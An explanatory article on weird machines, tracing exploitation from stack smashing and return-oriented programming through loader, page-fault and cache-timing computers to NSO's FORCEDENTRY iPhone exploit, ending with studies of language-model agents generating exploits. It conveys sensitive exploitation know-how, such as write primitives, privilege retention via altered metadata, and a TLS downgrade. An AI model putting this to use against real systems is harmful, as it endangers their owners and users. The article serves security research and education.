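# Weird machines: exploitation as programming a system's unintended computation

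## What a weird machine is

A weird machine is an unintended computer inside an ordinary program or piece of hardware. It arises from the way the system stores information and reacts to input, and an outsider can program it by sending specially crafted input. The idea comes from computer security, where it explains how attackers take over a program through a flaw. They find a weird machine in the target, and the exploit is the program they write for it.

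Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, introduced the term. On his web page *What are Weird Machines?* he dates it to an invited talk he gave in 2009. He gave a shorter version of the talk in December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. In April 2011 Thomas Dullien, an exploit researcher who also works under the name Halvar Flake, centered a talk on the term. Dullien (2011), in *Exploitation and state machines*, credited Bratus with the name but described the underlying ideas as folklore. He said that everyone who had built sophisticated exploits knew parts of them, and that somebody ought to write them down.

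*Exploit Programming*, by Bratus, Michael Locasto, Anna Shubina, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman, appeared in December 2011 in the magazine of the computing association USENIX. Patterson and Sassaman had begun developing language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, in 2009. The article is in memory of Sassaman, who died in July 2011.

### Programs as states and transitions

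A running program's state is everything it holds in memory at a given moment. The state and the next input together determine what the program does next. An input moves the program into another state, and this move is called a transition. A system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them is a finite-state machine. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) drew such a machine as a graph in which input moves it along the arrows. Real computers have finite memory, so any program running on one is in principle a finite-state machine, though usually with far too many states to write out.

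Suppose an electronic lock opens on the digits 4 and 7, in that order. Its designer needs three states: no correct digit so far, first digit correct, and open. The lock's chip records them as 0, 1 and 2 in a single byte of memory. A byte can hold 256 values, so the other 253 have no meaning in the design and never occur while everything works. If a fault puts a 9 there, the lock's software still applies its rules to it, and the result depends on details the designer had no reason to think about. The lock jams if the code opens the door only when the number equals 2, but the door opens if the code checks for any number greater than 1.

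The three-state lock is the intended machine, meaning the set of states and transitions that the designer meant the program to have. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) calls this the "intended finite-state machine". The 9 is a weird state because it corresponds to no state of the intended machine and to no step between two such states. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the program enter a weird state. Failing hardware can also cause this, but Dullien thinks the most common source is probably human error in writing the program. Many of these errors let input overwrite memory that it should never change, which programmers call memory corruption.

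Dullien's 2011 talk described what happens once a program enters a weird state. The number of possible states grows enormously, and the program's original transition rules still apply, turning each absurd state into another. Most of these transitions end in a crash, but he pointed out that the result is less useless than it sounds, because at most moments, most of the instructions an ordinary processor could execute would also crash the program. A system that keeps processing input from a weird state is, in effect, a new computer, and this is the weird machine in the strict sense.

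### Data that chooses what runs next

The best-known kind of memory corruption is the buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data, such as a name of up to 100 characters. If the program copies in a longer name without checking its length, the extra characters overwrite whatever lies past the end of the buffer. On many systems, that includes a return address, the location where the computer resumes after a called routine finishes. The computer keeps this address on the stack, the area of memory that also holds the routine's buffers. An overlong name can replace the address, so that when the routine finishes normally, the computer resumes at an address taken from the input.

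*Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* (1996), by Aleph One, is the classic explanation, published in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. In his version, the overlong input also carried a short piece of machine code, and the false return address pointed to it. Bratus and colleagues considered the deeper point to be that the input did nothing by itself. The program's own copying loop did the overwriting, and its own return step handed over control. Readers who concentrated on the injected code could easily miss this.

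Attackers soon left out their own code altogether. In 1997 a hacker writing as Solar Designer pointed the false return address at a standard library already in the target's memory, which contained code for starting a command shell. This worked even where the system blocked code on the stack from running. In May 2000 Tim Newsham chained several such library calls together. That October Gerardo Richarte described a way to write "any program, or almost any program" out of pieces of the target, using data the attacker had laid out to pass control from one piece to the next. Academic researchers named the technique return-oriented programming in 2008. Sergey Bratus (2010), in *Hackers and Computer Science*, remarked that academia had needed about ten years to see the power of the idea. He concluded that defenders have to watch for malicious computation, because looking only for malicious code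 will miss an exploit that contains none.

### A weird instruction

A weird instruction is an effect that an attacker can reliably cause with a crafted input and use as a building block for a program. Bratus and colleagues took one of their examples from the original version of Doug Lea's memory allocator.

An allocator is the part of a program that hands out blocks of memory on request and takes them back when the program has finished with them. Lea's allocator kept the returned blocks on a list. Each free block stored the addresses of the blocks before and after it in a small header, right next to the space where programs put their data. To take a block off the list, the allocator linked its two neighbours to each other. It read both neighbours' addresses from the block's header and wrote the address of one into the other.

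Now suppose that the program has an overflow bug that lets overlong input spill out of one block and into the header of the next. The attacker fills that header with two numbers of their own choosing. When the program later frees the block, the allocator does its usual bookkeeping, which treats one number as an address and writes the other, a four-byte value, to that address. Bratus and colleagues called this a "weird MOV instruction", after the ordinary processor instruction that copies a value. The allocator does what its author wrote. The bug is in some other piece of code, perhaps by a programmer who has never looked at the allocator.

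The same effect can come from C's standard routine for printing text from a template, in which special codes mark where values should go. One little-known code makes the routine write the number of characters printed so far to an address it takes from the stack. If a program lets a user supply the template, the user can control the number written, by varying how much text is printed, and can influence where it goes. Printing and memory management are unrelated in the intended machine, yet both gave attackers a way to write to an address of their choice. Exploit writers were by then treating these effects as an instruction set, and they gave the allocator's version a mnemonic in the style of assembly language, aa4bmo, for "almost arbitrary 4 bytes mirrored overwrite".

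### Input as the program

Programmers ordinarily think of code and data as separate. Code runs, while data "kind of sits there", as Bratus put it in *What hacker research taught me*, his slides for a 2010 conference. On this view, the program is a list of instructions and the input is the material they work on.

Dullien's 2017 paper reversed the usual view of program and data. It treats everything the computer does between one input and the next as a single step, since an outsider cannot see inside it. Each input the outsider can choose then acts like a processor instruction, because it changes the target's memory in a definite way that the target's fixed code determines. So from the outside, the sequence of inputs is the program, and the contents of the target's memory are the data it works on. Each side regards what it controls as the program and the rest as data, and there is no mathematical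 reason to prefer either view. Bratus and colleagues similarly argued that machine code is itself only data to a processor, whose circuits behave predictably when they receive input in the right format.

This is true of any software that reacts to input, and it is normally harmless. A person pressing digits on the lock is programming it in this sense, but the only available programs are sequences of digits, and the designer has decided what each one does. Viewing input as a program starts to matter when an attacker can reach a weird state, because the same inputs then drive the system through states whose number and behaviour nobody knows.

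A weird machine's instruction set has no manual, so the attacker has to work it out from the target's code and the particular weird state in which the machine starts. The instructions are often very awkward to use. Attackers can reuse some of this work, because different versions of a program tend to contain similar weird machines. Dullien observed in 2016 that attackers specialise in particular targets and build up libraries for them, just as other programmers do.

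He also thought this explained why mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, kept failing. His 2011 slides presented the pattern as a small program with an endless loop. Attackers use one path to program the weird machine, defenders block that path, attackers change the path slightly, and after some months or years the new path becomes public and the cycle starts again. Each time, the defenders stop one program from working but leave the weird machine that ran it in place.

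### Exploits as proofs

Bratus and colleagues described the making of an exploit as three steps:

1. Identify structures in the target that let crafted input affect its internal state.
2. Distil the effects of those structures into separate, manageable primitives.
3. Combine inputs and primitives into a program that takes control of the target's computation.

In the allocator example, the first step is to notice that an overflow can reach a block's header. The second is to turn the overflow into a reliable way to write a chosen value to a chosen address. The third is to use such writes, and any other primitives the target offers, to reach a goal. Much of the work is preparation. Alexander Sotirov showed in 2007 that a careful sequence of ordinary memory requests can make the allocator place a vulnerable block directly beside the one the attacker wants to corrupt, an arrangement the programmer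 would have thought very unlikely. By 2011, Bratus and colleagues regarded the second and third steps as a well-understood craft. The first still depended on insight, and they hoped LangSec would show where to look.

They then made a stronger claim, that a working exploit is a constructive proof, which shows that something exists by producing it. The exploit makes the target perform a computation that people believed it could not, and so proves that the target contains a machine able to perform it. They illustrated such a belief with the Good Times hoax, an email warning of the terrible things that would happen to anyone who opened a certain message. Experts laughed, since plain text could not hijack a mail program. A few years later, mail programs accepted messages with active code in them, and telling people not to open suspicious emails became serious advice.

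They meant "proof" rigorously, in the sense used by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read, check and reuse its proof, and that a long string of formal deductions convinces hardly anyone. Exploits circulate in much the same way, and a doubter can also run them. Bratus and Shubina stated the logic more precisely in *Overlooked Foundations* (2017). If the designers have written down what the system must never do or reveal (its security properties), one exploit is a counterexample to the theorem that the system has those properties.

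An exploit shows that the unintended computer can do at least what the exploit does, but not how much more it can do. Failure to find an exploit is very weak evidence that none exists. Dullien made this point about crashes, which engineers often try to sort into dangerous and harmless. To show that a crash is harmless, they would have to trace it back to the original mistake, which may have happened hours earlier, and then explore every state that an attacker could reach from there.

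### How powerful the hidden computer is

Researchers who find a weird machine usually want to describe how much it can compute, and most often they ask whether it is Turing-complete. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Two counters are enough for Turing-completeness, if a program can increase them, decrease them, test them for zero and choose its next step based on the result.

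In a 2010 talk, *Hacking & Computer Science*, Bratus said that the weird machine inside a target is usually "Turing-complete or close", and his slides noted that memory corruption can turn a finite-state machine into a Turing-complete environment. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) lists several families of exploit technique, including return-oriented programming, whose generality researchers demonstrated by showing that they are Turing-complete.

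Dullien objected that Turing-completeness is the wrong measure of an attack's power. A program written solely to simulate a two-counter machine for its users would be Turing-complete and perfectly safe, since no input would make it break a security property. Conversely, an attacker who wants to steal one password does not need a general-purpose computer. For Dullien, the way to show an attack's power is to violate a security property, and Turing-completeness becomes really alarming only when the computation can act on any part of memory. He is right about attacks, but Turing-completeness is still informative about a component that everyone took for passive data, because nobody can predict in general, by inspection, how a component that can compute anything will behave.

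The term has spread beyond corrupted memory. In 2014, Bratus, Patterson, Shapiro, Shubina and others argued that "a mixture of bugs or features" sooner or later turns connected code into an engine for running hostile input. Features alone can be enough. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) applies the term to the software that encrypts web connections, and finds the building blocks for arbitrary computation in two standard functions, resuming an earlier session and checking certificates. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) extends it to pairs of processing stages that are each correct and form a weird machine only when one feeds the other. In this looser sense, a weird machine is any unintended computer that inputs can program, whether or not the system has ever entered a weird state.

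## Computers found in a program loader, a memory manager and processor caches

Some weird machines in this looser sense run without a bug, on parts of a computer that are working as designed. Researchers have run their own computations on the software that loads programs, the hardware that manages memory, and the caches inside a processor.

### The program loader

A Linux program file in ELF (Executable and Linkable Format) contains machine code and metadata that the system uses to place the code in memory and connect it to shared libraries. Most programs call library functions, but the compiler cannot know where in memory those functions will be, so the file includes a table of relocation entries. Each entry specifies a value to write and the address to write it to. Before the program's own code starts, system software called the runtime loader loads the libraries and processes this table.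 The loader can calculate an entry's value from a symbol, which is a record of the name, value and size of a function or piece of data.

Shapiro, Bratus and Smith (2013), in *"Weird Machines" in ELF*, treated the relocation table as a program and the loader as the processor that runs it. They needed only three of the 37 types of relocation entry defined in the specification they used. Symbols served as registers, the slots where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on.

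Moving and adding data was very easy. One type of entry writes a fixed number to an address, another copies bytes from the place a symbol points to, and the third adds a constant to a symbol's value and writes the sum. If the symbol's value is 1 and the entry's constant is 2, the loader writes 3. The symbols are also in memory, so an entry can write its result into a symbol for a later entry to use. An entry can also rewrite a later entry in the table before the loader processes it.

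Branches and loops were harder, because the loader has no feature for skipping or repeating entries. It reads them in order until it reaches an end address, then follows a link to the next file, such as a library, and processes that file's table. But it keeps the end address, the link, and the location and size of each table in ordinary memory, where relocation entries can overwrite them. Shapiro and colleagues made the link lead back to the same file, changed the recorded location of the table to the entry they wanted to run next, and then set the end address to zero. The loader stops reading, follows the link, and jumps to the chosen entry. Jumping to an earlier entry makes a loop.

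Shapiro and colleagues built a conditional jump using a rare type of symbol meant for functions that come in several versions. For such a symbol, the loader checks one field of the record. If the field is zero, it uses the symbol's value directly. Otherwise it calls a function and uses the number it returns. They copied the number they wanted to test into that field, picked a function that always returns zero, and set the symbol's value to a very high address. They then had the loader write the result over its own end address. If the tested number is not zero, the end address becomes zero and the loader jumps. If the tested number is zero, the end address becomes very high and the loader continues to the next entry.

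To show that these pieces were enough, they built a compiler called Cobbler. It translates Brainfuck, a tiny Turing-complete programming language, into relocation entries and symbols, omitting only the input and output commands. Cobbler adds the result to an existing program file. The loader runs the added entries, then the original ones, then a few that restore its bookkeeping, and the program starts as usual. The loader has some sanity checks, including a flag that stops it from processing the same table twice, but further entries can reset the flag. The technique also works on systems that load libraries at random addresses to stop attackers from guessing where anything is, because the loader keeps a list of where it put everything and the entries can read it.

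The demonstration ran on one version of Ubuntu Linux and only on programs whose own code sits at a fixed address, as most did at the time. It also required permission to change the program file, and anyone with that permission can usually change the machine code too, so the loader's weird machine gives an attacker little new power. It matters more for people who check files, since they have tended to assume that only code can carry out computation. Shapiro and colleagues pointed to a tool that signed certain sections of an ELF file, which it found by name, but not the metadata that describes where those sections are.

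### The page-fault machine

The loader executes ordinary instructions while it interprets the table, but Bangert, Bratus and colleagues made a 32-bit Intel-type processor compute without completing any instruction (*The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, 2013).

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor translates these into physical addresses using page tables, which the operating system maintains for blocks of memory called pages. If a program accesses a page that has no valid translation, the processor raises a page fault, which interrupts the program and starts a handler, a routine whose address the operating system has listed in another table. Usually the handler fixes the problem and the program continues. Bangert and colleagues gave the handler an invalid address too. The processor then faults while fetching the handler's first instruction, goes to the next handler, and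 faults again, without end.

Each of these faults makes the processor do some work through hardware task switching, an old and now little-used feature. On a fault, the processor can save its registers to one area of memory and load a new set from another. One of these registers is the stack pointer, which holds the address of the top of the stack. For page faults, the processor also puts a four-byte error code on the new stack, which lowers the stack pointer by four. The machine uses this subtraction for its arithmetic. *Instruction-less computation* (2015) gives a simplified account in which each stored number is a task whose stack pointer holds four times that number, so one error code lowers the number by one.

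The machine has a single instruction, which Bangert and colleagues named movdbz. It takes a number from a source cell, subtracts one, stores the result in a destination cell and goes on to the next instruction. If the number was already zero, it stores zero and branches to a different instruction. The hardware carries it out like this:

1. A fault makes the processor load a task whose stack pointer comes from the source cell.
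2. The processor tries to put the error code on the stack.
3. If that succeeds, the number has gone down by one. The processor tries to run the invalid handler and raises another page fault, which makes it save the reduced number to the destination cell and load the task for the next instruction.
4. If the number was zero, the error code would land outside valid memory. The processor raises a double fault, its response to an error in handling an earlier fault. The table sends double faults to a different task, which is the branch.

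Loading a task also switches the page tables, so the same memory address can refer to the source cell when the processor enters the task and to the destination cell when it leaves.

This one instruction is enough to build the other instructions. For example, a program can subtract Y from X by repeatedly lowering both by one until Y reaches zero. Bangert and colleagues showed that movdbz could reproduce another one-instruction computer that earlier work had proved Turing-complete.

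Intel's designers had tried to prevent endless loops of this kind. The processor marks a task as busy on entering it and will not enter a busy task again. But the mark is in the same memory that task switches write to, so Bangert and colleagues arranged for every switch to overwrite it with a clean copy. The processor also resets the computer if a fault occurs during a double fault, so the instruction after a branch must not run into a zero as well. To prevent this, the researchers usually inserted an extra instruction that put a large number into the empty cell.

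The demonstration program was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The faults computed each new generation, using 31 movdbz instructions per cell, and ordinary code then drew the grid on the screen. Each location in the machine's memory held only a ten-bit number, and the compiler could handle programs of at most a few thousand instructions.

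Bangert and colleagues said they had found neither a vulnerability in the processor nor an exploit for it. Only an operating system's kernel can write the tables involved, and the demonstration ran on a minimal kernel they had written for it. They were challenging an assumption in formal security models of processors, which generally describe what the instructions do and treat the record of executed instructions as a complete account of the computation. For the Game of Life, that record would be empty while the grid was changing. None of the emulators and tracing tools they used reproduced all the hardware behaviour on which the machine depends.

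### Logic gates made from cache timing

The page-fault machine uses behaviour that Intel documents, but a more recent family of weird machines uses timing, which the official description of a processor's instructions does not specify.

A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. *Computing with Time* (Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues, 2021) reports that reading a variable typically took about 36 clock cycles if it was in the cache and about 220 if it had to come from main memory. The program gets the same value either way. Evtyushkin and colleagues used this difference to store a bit, which is 1 if a chosen variable is in the cache and 0 if it is not. Reading the variable sets the bit to 1, and an instruction that flushes the variable from the cache sets it to 0. A program finds the bit's value by timing a read of the variable, which also changes a 0 to a 1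 because the read brings the variable into the cache.

The machine computes with these bits using instructions that the processor executes provisionally. When an instruction has to wait for a slow result, the processor predicts the outcome and provisionally executes what comes next. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache. This provisional work can continue only until the processor detects the mistake.

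*Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple AND gate of a kind that earlier researchers had already built. The gate has two input variables and one output variable, and each represents 1 if it is in the cache and 0 if it is not. The output starts outside the cache. During provisional execution, the processor has to read the first input to work out where the second is, and the second to work out where the output is. If both inputs are in the cache, it has time to fetch the output into the cache, so the output bit becomes 1. If either input has to come from main memory, time runs out and the output bit stays 0. The processor runs no AND instruction, and all the numbers involved are zeros. An OR gate needs only two separate attempts to fetch the output, one through each input.

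The 2021 gates were slow, and the faster ones made more mistakes. The original AND gate, which took its inputs from the processor's record of past branches and from its instruction cache, was right in 319,994 of 320,000 trials and ran about 67,000 times a second. A version that used only the data cache ran about 1.7 million times a second and was right about 98% of the time. As a test, Evtyushkin and colleagues computed SHA-1, a standard function that turns a message into a short fingerprint. A single wrong bit along the way produces a completely different fingerprint, so they ran each gate many times and took a vote among the results. All ten attempts gave the right answer, but each took about 26 minutes to process a two-block message, compared with a tiny fraction of a second using ordinary instructions.

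Wang, Brown and Wahby (2023), in *The ghost is the machine*, showed that such gates can use any mechanism that makes the processor run ahead, not just the Intel feature that Evtyushkin and colleagues had used for their faster gates. The gates also work on AMD and ARM processors. In the same year, a design by Katzman and colleagues cut the time for the SHA-1 computation to 923 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues' 2024 design represents each bit by two places in the cache, exactly one of which should be filled. Inverting a bit, which earlier designs did in a separate step, only requires swapping the two. If both places are full or both are empty, an error has occurred and the program runs the circuit again. This removed most of the overhead of error correction, since earlier designs repeated everything whether or not it had failed. Wang and colleagues also wrote the first compiler that turns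 ordinary C code into cache gates. On eight types of AMD and Intel processor, rented from Amazon's cloud, two-block SHA-1 took 39 to 56 milliseconds and was right at least 97.8% of the time. Encrypting one block with the standard cipher AES took 204 to 348 milliseconds, with accuracy of at least 99.7%.

These circuits cannot loop or choose between branches, so ordinary code has to connect them into longer computations. *Transient Architectural Execution* (Wang, Brown and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit. Its design turns the hidden state back into ordinary numbers while the processor is still running ahead, computes on them with normal instructions, and hides the result again before the processor discards its work. This allows branches and memory access. The design also ran AES 543 times faster than the 2024 design, at 96.05% accuracy, though the comparison is not quite like for like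 because the new version uses the processor's built-in AES instructions and the old one built the cipher from gates. In this design, the side effects mostly carry data between steps, and the processor's ordinary circuits do the arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that calling such code a weird machine arguably misuses the term. Strictly, the weird machine is the processor with all its observable side effects, and the gates are programs that run on it.

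### What Turing-completeness proves

The evidence for general computing power varies between these cases. For the loader, there is a compiler from a language known to be Turing-complete, and for page faults, there is a reduction to a known one-instruction computer. The cache gates include NAND, which can be used to build every other logic gate, but this alone gives only circuits of a fixed size. In a 2024 version of *Computing with Time*, the researchers said they had proofs of full Turing-completeness but left them out of the article.

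Such a proof shows that a component contains an unexpected computer, but not that an attacker gains anything from it. Programming the loader requires the ability to change the program file, programming the page-fault hardware requires control of the kernel, and using cache gates requires already running code on the processor. Anyone who can do one of these things can already compute by ordinary means. Dullien's objection that only the violation of a security property demonstrates an attack's power applies to all three.

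Shapiro and colleagues likewise thought it would be a mistake to treat a Turing-complete machine like theirs as more dangerous in practice than a simple one that gives the attacker full control. They supported this with a second demonstration, using the Unix program ping, which tests network connections. Ping started with administrator rights and gave them up early on. They altered its metadata so that the loader connected two of its library calls to the wrong functions. The altered ping kept its rights and would run any program named in one of its options. This took nine relocation entries and one symbol, with no change to ping's code. They also described how, in the Mac's program format, changing a single letter in the metadata could stop a program from giving up its rights, because the names of the functions for setting and reading a user's identity differ by one letter.

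A label that applies to both the Game of Life and a dangerous attack, but not to the nine entries, is therefore a poor measure of danger. Bratus and Bangert wished for "a more granular scale better suited to exploit power" in the slides for their 2013 talk *Page Fault Liberation Army*.

In 2017, Bratus and Shubina proposed testing instead whether attacks can be composed from smaller parts, which is closer to how exploit writers work. To pass, each part must have a dependable effect and leave the system in a condition where the next part will still work. Universal parts can fail this test, as the first cache gates did. These gates took their inputs from the branch record and the instruction cache but left their output in the data cache, so one gate could not feed another directly. They also failed when repeated, because the processor learned the pattern of branches and stopped guessing wrong.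 Evtyushkin and colleagues had to read out every result with ordinary instructions and write it back in, until they designed gates that used the data cache for both input and output.

Researchers can also measure how reliably the parts combine. On one AMD processor, the 2024 design without error correction got a 32-gate circuit right 99.5% of the time, a 544-gate circuit 68.9% of the time and a 2,524-gate circuit only 1.4% of the time. These figures are a much better guide to what someone could build than a statement that the gates are universal. But parts that combine well are dangerous only if some combination reaches something that a security property protects.

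*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, an August 2026 paper by Michael Collins and colleagues, gives an example in which nearly the same functions from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, protect a connection in one program and undermine it in another. The researchers wrote a server that was supposed to release a secret only over a strongly encrypted connection. The server checked the encryption once, when the connection opened, and stored the result. But the version of the protocol they used lets the two sides renegotiate their encryption partway through. A client connected with strong encryption, renegotiated down to a weaker kind and asked for the secret, and the server sent it in every trial. The researchers also wrote a client that records the details of its connection and checks them again each time it reads data. This client detected the same downgrade on the first read.

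Collins and colleagues present a theorem that both programs are Turing-complete, and conclude from it that Turing-completeness alone does not indicate whether a program is correct. The conclusion is right, but the theorem supports it weakly. They acknowledge that their proofs are only sketches, which match each component of a Turing machine to some feature of the software without encoding an actual machine. The matches are loose. For the vulnerable server, they count a small record that includes the remembered answer as the memory, and a comparison of the key length with 256 as the arithmetic. By that standard, most programs with a loop and a stored variable would be Turing-complete. The argument also does not show that an outsider could make the server compute whatever they chose. Shapiro and colleagues, by contrast, had a compiler whose output anyone could run.

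The downgrade does not depend on the theorem. It breaks a rule that the server was written to enforce, using four calls to standard OpenSSL functions and no general computation. The result is limited because the researchers planted the flaw themselves and tested it on a version of OpenSSL that no longer receives security fixes. The current version of the protocol, TLS 1.3, has dropped this form of renegotiation, and they did not test whether its replacement allows the same mistake.

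## An iPhone exploit that built a computer from image-drawing commands

A weird machine is much more useful to an attacker on a device where they have no other way to run code. In 2021, spyware reached iPhones with the help of a weird machine whose instructions were the drawing commands of an old image format.

### A message that nobody had to open

In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital spying, examined the iPhone of an anonymous Saudi activist and found that it had been infected with Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group sells to governments. When the researchers later re-examined a backup of the phone, they found several files that had arrived immediately before the infection. They sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Apple confirmed that the files exploited a previously unknown flaw and released a fix on 13 September.

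In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) gave the exploit that name and estimated that NSO had used it since at least February. They were highly confident that NSO was responsible, partly because the spyware left a half-deleted record of a kind they had seen only in Pegasus infections. Others besides the Saudi activist were targeted. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* quotes an earlier Citizen Lab finding that Pegasus had infected the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists, some through FORCEDENTRY or an older exploit called KISMET.

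The exploit required no action from the phone's owner. In 2016, Pegasus attackers were still texting targets a link and hoping they would tap it. Ian Beer and Samuel Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, analysed the new exploit in *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit* and found that an attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username.

The files' names ended in .gif, the extension for short animated images. Apple wanted these animations to repeat endlessly in its messaging app, so the phone made an altered copy of each one before showing the message. The copying software identified each file's format from its contents rather than its name, so anyone who could send a message could reach the code for more than 20 image formats, some of them obscure and complicated. Four of the files were really PDF documents, each containing an image in the JBIG2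 format.

This copying also took place outside BlastDoor, an isolated process that Apple introduced in iOS 14 to handle untrusted messages. Marczak and colleagues suspected that BlastDoor had blocked the route KISMET used, and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. If so, this was another round of the cycle Dullien had described ten years earlier.

### Drawing with logic

JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s and compresses images whose pixels are all black or white. Office scanners used it for text. The software finds similar shapes, such as all the e's on a page, stores one of them, and lists the places to draw it. Software that does this carelessly can confuse similar characters, and some scanned invoices came out with the wrong figures.

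To avoid such errors, the format can also store corrections. Suppose a stored shape contains the row of pixels 01110, where 1 is black, and the original letter had 01100. The correction is 00010, which marks the one pixel that differs. The decoder combines the stored row and the correction with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, and gets back 01100.

Corrections can also use AND (1 if both bits are 1), OR (1 if at least one bit is 1), and XNOR (the opposite of XOR). They can work on pixels already on the page as well as on stored shapes. In the intended machine, these operations only adjust black and white dots within a picture.

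The flaw was in how the decoder counted the shapes it needed to reserve memory for. A specially made file could push the total past the largest number the counter could hold, so the count restarted from near zero. The decoder then reserved far too little memory, and the excess data overwrote its record of the page's height. The decoder used this height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page, so an enormous false height made it accept commands that drew on memory far outside the image.

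From then on, the phone was in a weird state. The decoder still applied its ordinary rules, but its "pixels" could now be any bits in the program's memory. A command that combined one chosen bit with another was a weird instruction.

### An adder made of pixels

Logic operations on single bits are enough to do arithmetic. In binary, as in decimal, a person adds two numbers column by column from the right and carries a digit when a column overflows. Each column has three input bits: one digit from each number, A and B, and the carry C from the column to its right. Five operations produce the column's result:

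1. A XOR B gives a bit, X.
2. X XOR C gives the sum digit.
3. A AND B gives a bit, P.
4. X AND C gives a bit, Q.
5. P OR Q gives the carry for the next column.

Adding 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, takes two columns:

| Column | A | B | C | X | Sum digit | P | Q | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

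The final carry and the two sum digits make 100, which is 4.

Sixty-four such columns can add numbers of the size an iPhone's processor uses for memory addresses. This textbook design takes about 320 operations. In practice it takes more, because drawing one bit onto another replaces the second, so the program has to copy any bit it will need again. A comparator is simpler. XNOR gives 1 wherever two digits match, and if the program joins all 64 results with AND, the final bit is 1 only if the two numbers are equal. A register can be a row of bits set aside to hold a number.

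Beer and Groß found that the exploit contained more than 70,000 commands for such operations. Together, these commands formed a small computer with registers, a full 64-bit adder and a comparator, which the attackers used to search the phone's memory and do arithmetic on what they found. Dullien held that any input is a program, and this picture was one, but the attackers also had to build the processor that ran it.

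The length is probably due partly to the decoder, which goes through the file once, in order, and cannot skip or repeat a command. A program can still choose between two numbers by combining one with the comparator's answer and the other with the opposite answer, using AND, then merging the results with OR. But it has to write out every repetition in full. Beer and Groß joked that the compression format was Turing-complete, since AND and XOR can be combined into NAND. Strictly, as with the cache gates, this gives only circuits of a fixed size, which was all the attackers needed.

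### Why an image needed a computer

Once drawing commands could reach outside the page, the attackers could change almost anything in the program's memory if they knew its address. But systems such as iOS load software at partly random addresses, which differ from one phone to the next, and the attackers had to finish the file before sending it, without seeing the target phone's memory. The file's commands therefore had to search memory for recognisable values and calculate other addresses from them.

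Attackers who target web browsers can do this with JavaScript, because web pages can contain programs written in it. Their program can read a number from memory, calculate with it and decide what to write. Older attacks on PDF readers often used JavaScript too, but Apple's PDF software does not appear to run it, and JBIG2 has no built-in variables or arithmetic. The attackers therefore built a computer from JBIG2's image-drawing commands to do the calculations. It also ran the first steps of the next stage, breaking out of the restricted process that was copying the image.

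The sender of a FORCEDENTRY message started with only the target's phone number, unlike the programmers of the loader, the page-fault machine and the cache gates.

Apple fixed the counting flaw in iOS 14.8, then made broader changes. A week later, iOS 15 moved GIF handling entirely into BlastDoor, and in October an update for phones still on iOS 14 reduced the number of formats the copying process would accept. JBIG2 commands could still combine bits, which is harmless as long as they stay within the page.

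Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) described another NSO exploit that needed no action from the phone's owner, found on the device of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington. Citizen Lab believed that Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that restricts features for people at high risk, would have blocked it. The exploit also used a flaw in the code for a compressed image format, WebP. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes an initial hunch that the attackers had built another weird machine out of the format's features, but the hunch turned out to be completely wrong.

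### Exploits written by language models

Beer and Groß considered FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen, and thought NSO's abilities rivalled those of a handful of nation states. Working out an undocumented instruction set and writing a reliable program for it took rare expertise. In 2026, several groups measured how much of that work AI models can do.

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes his experiments with agents built on two language models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave them a previously unknown flaw, found by one of his own agents, in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. They had to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences, restrictions and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file.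 The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two.

Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. In the scenario with the most defences, GPT-5.2 had to write a file from a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed all file-access functions. After just over three hours, it found a chain of seven function calls that wrote the file. That run cost about $50, or about $150 including the three others he ran in parallel.

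Both models first turned the flaw into a reliable way to read and change the target's memory. Heelan compared this to an API, the set of commands a program offers to other programs. In weird-machine terms, the models worked out a set of weird instructions and then wrote programs with it.

Heelan gave two caveats. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript software in Chrome or Firefox, and the models used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, although the complete chains were new. He still expected that the computing a group could pay for, rather than the number of hackers it employed, would soon limit its ability to develop exploits. Exploits suit mass production because a computer can check one by running it and seeing whether the forbidden action happens. Heelan urged AI companies to spend very large budgets on targets such as Firefox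 and the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero.

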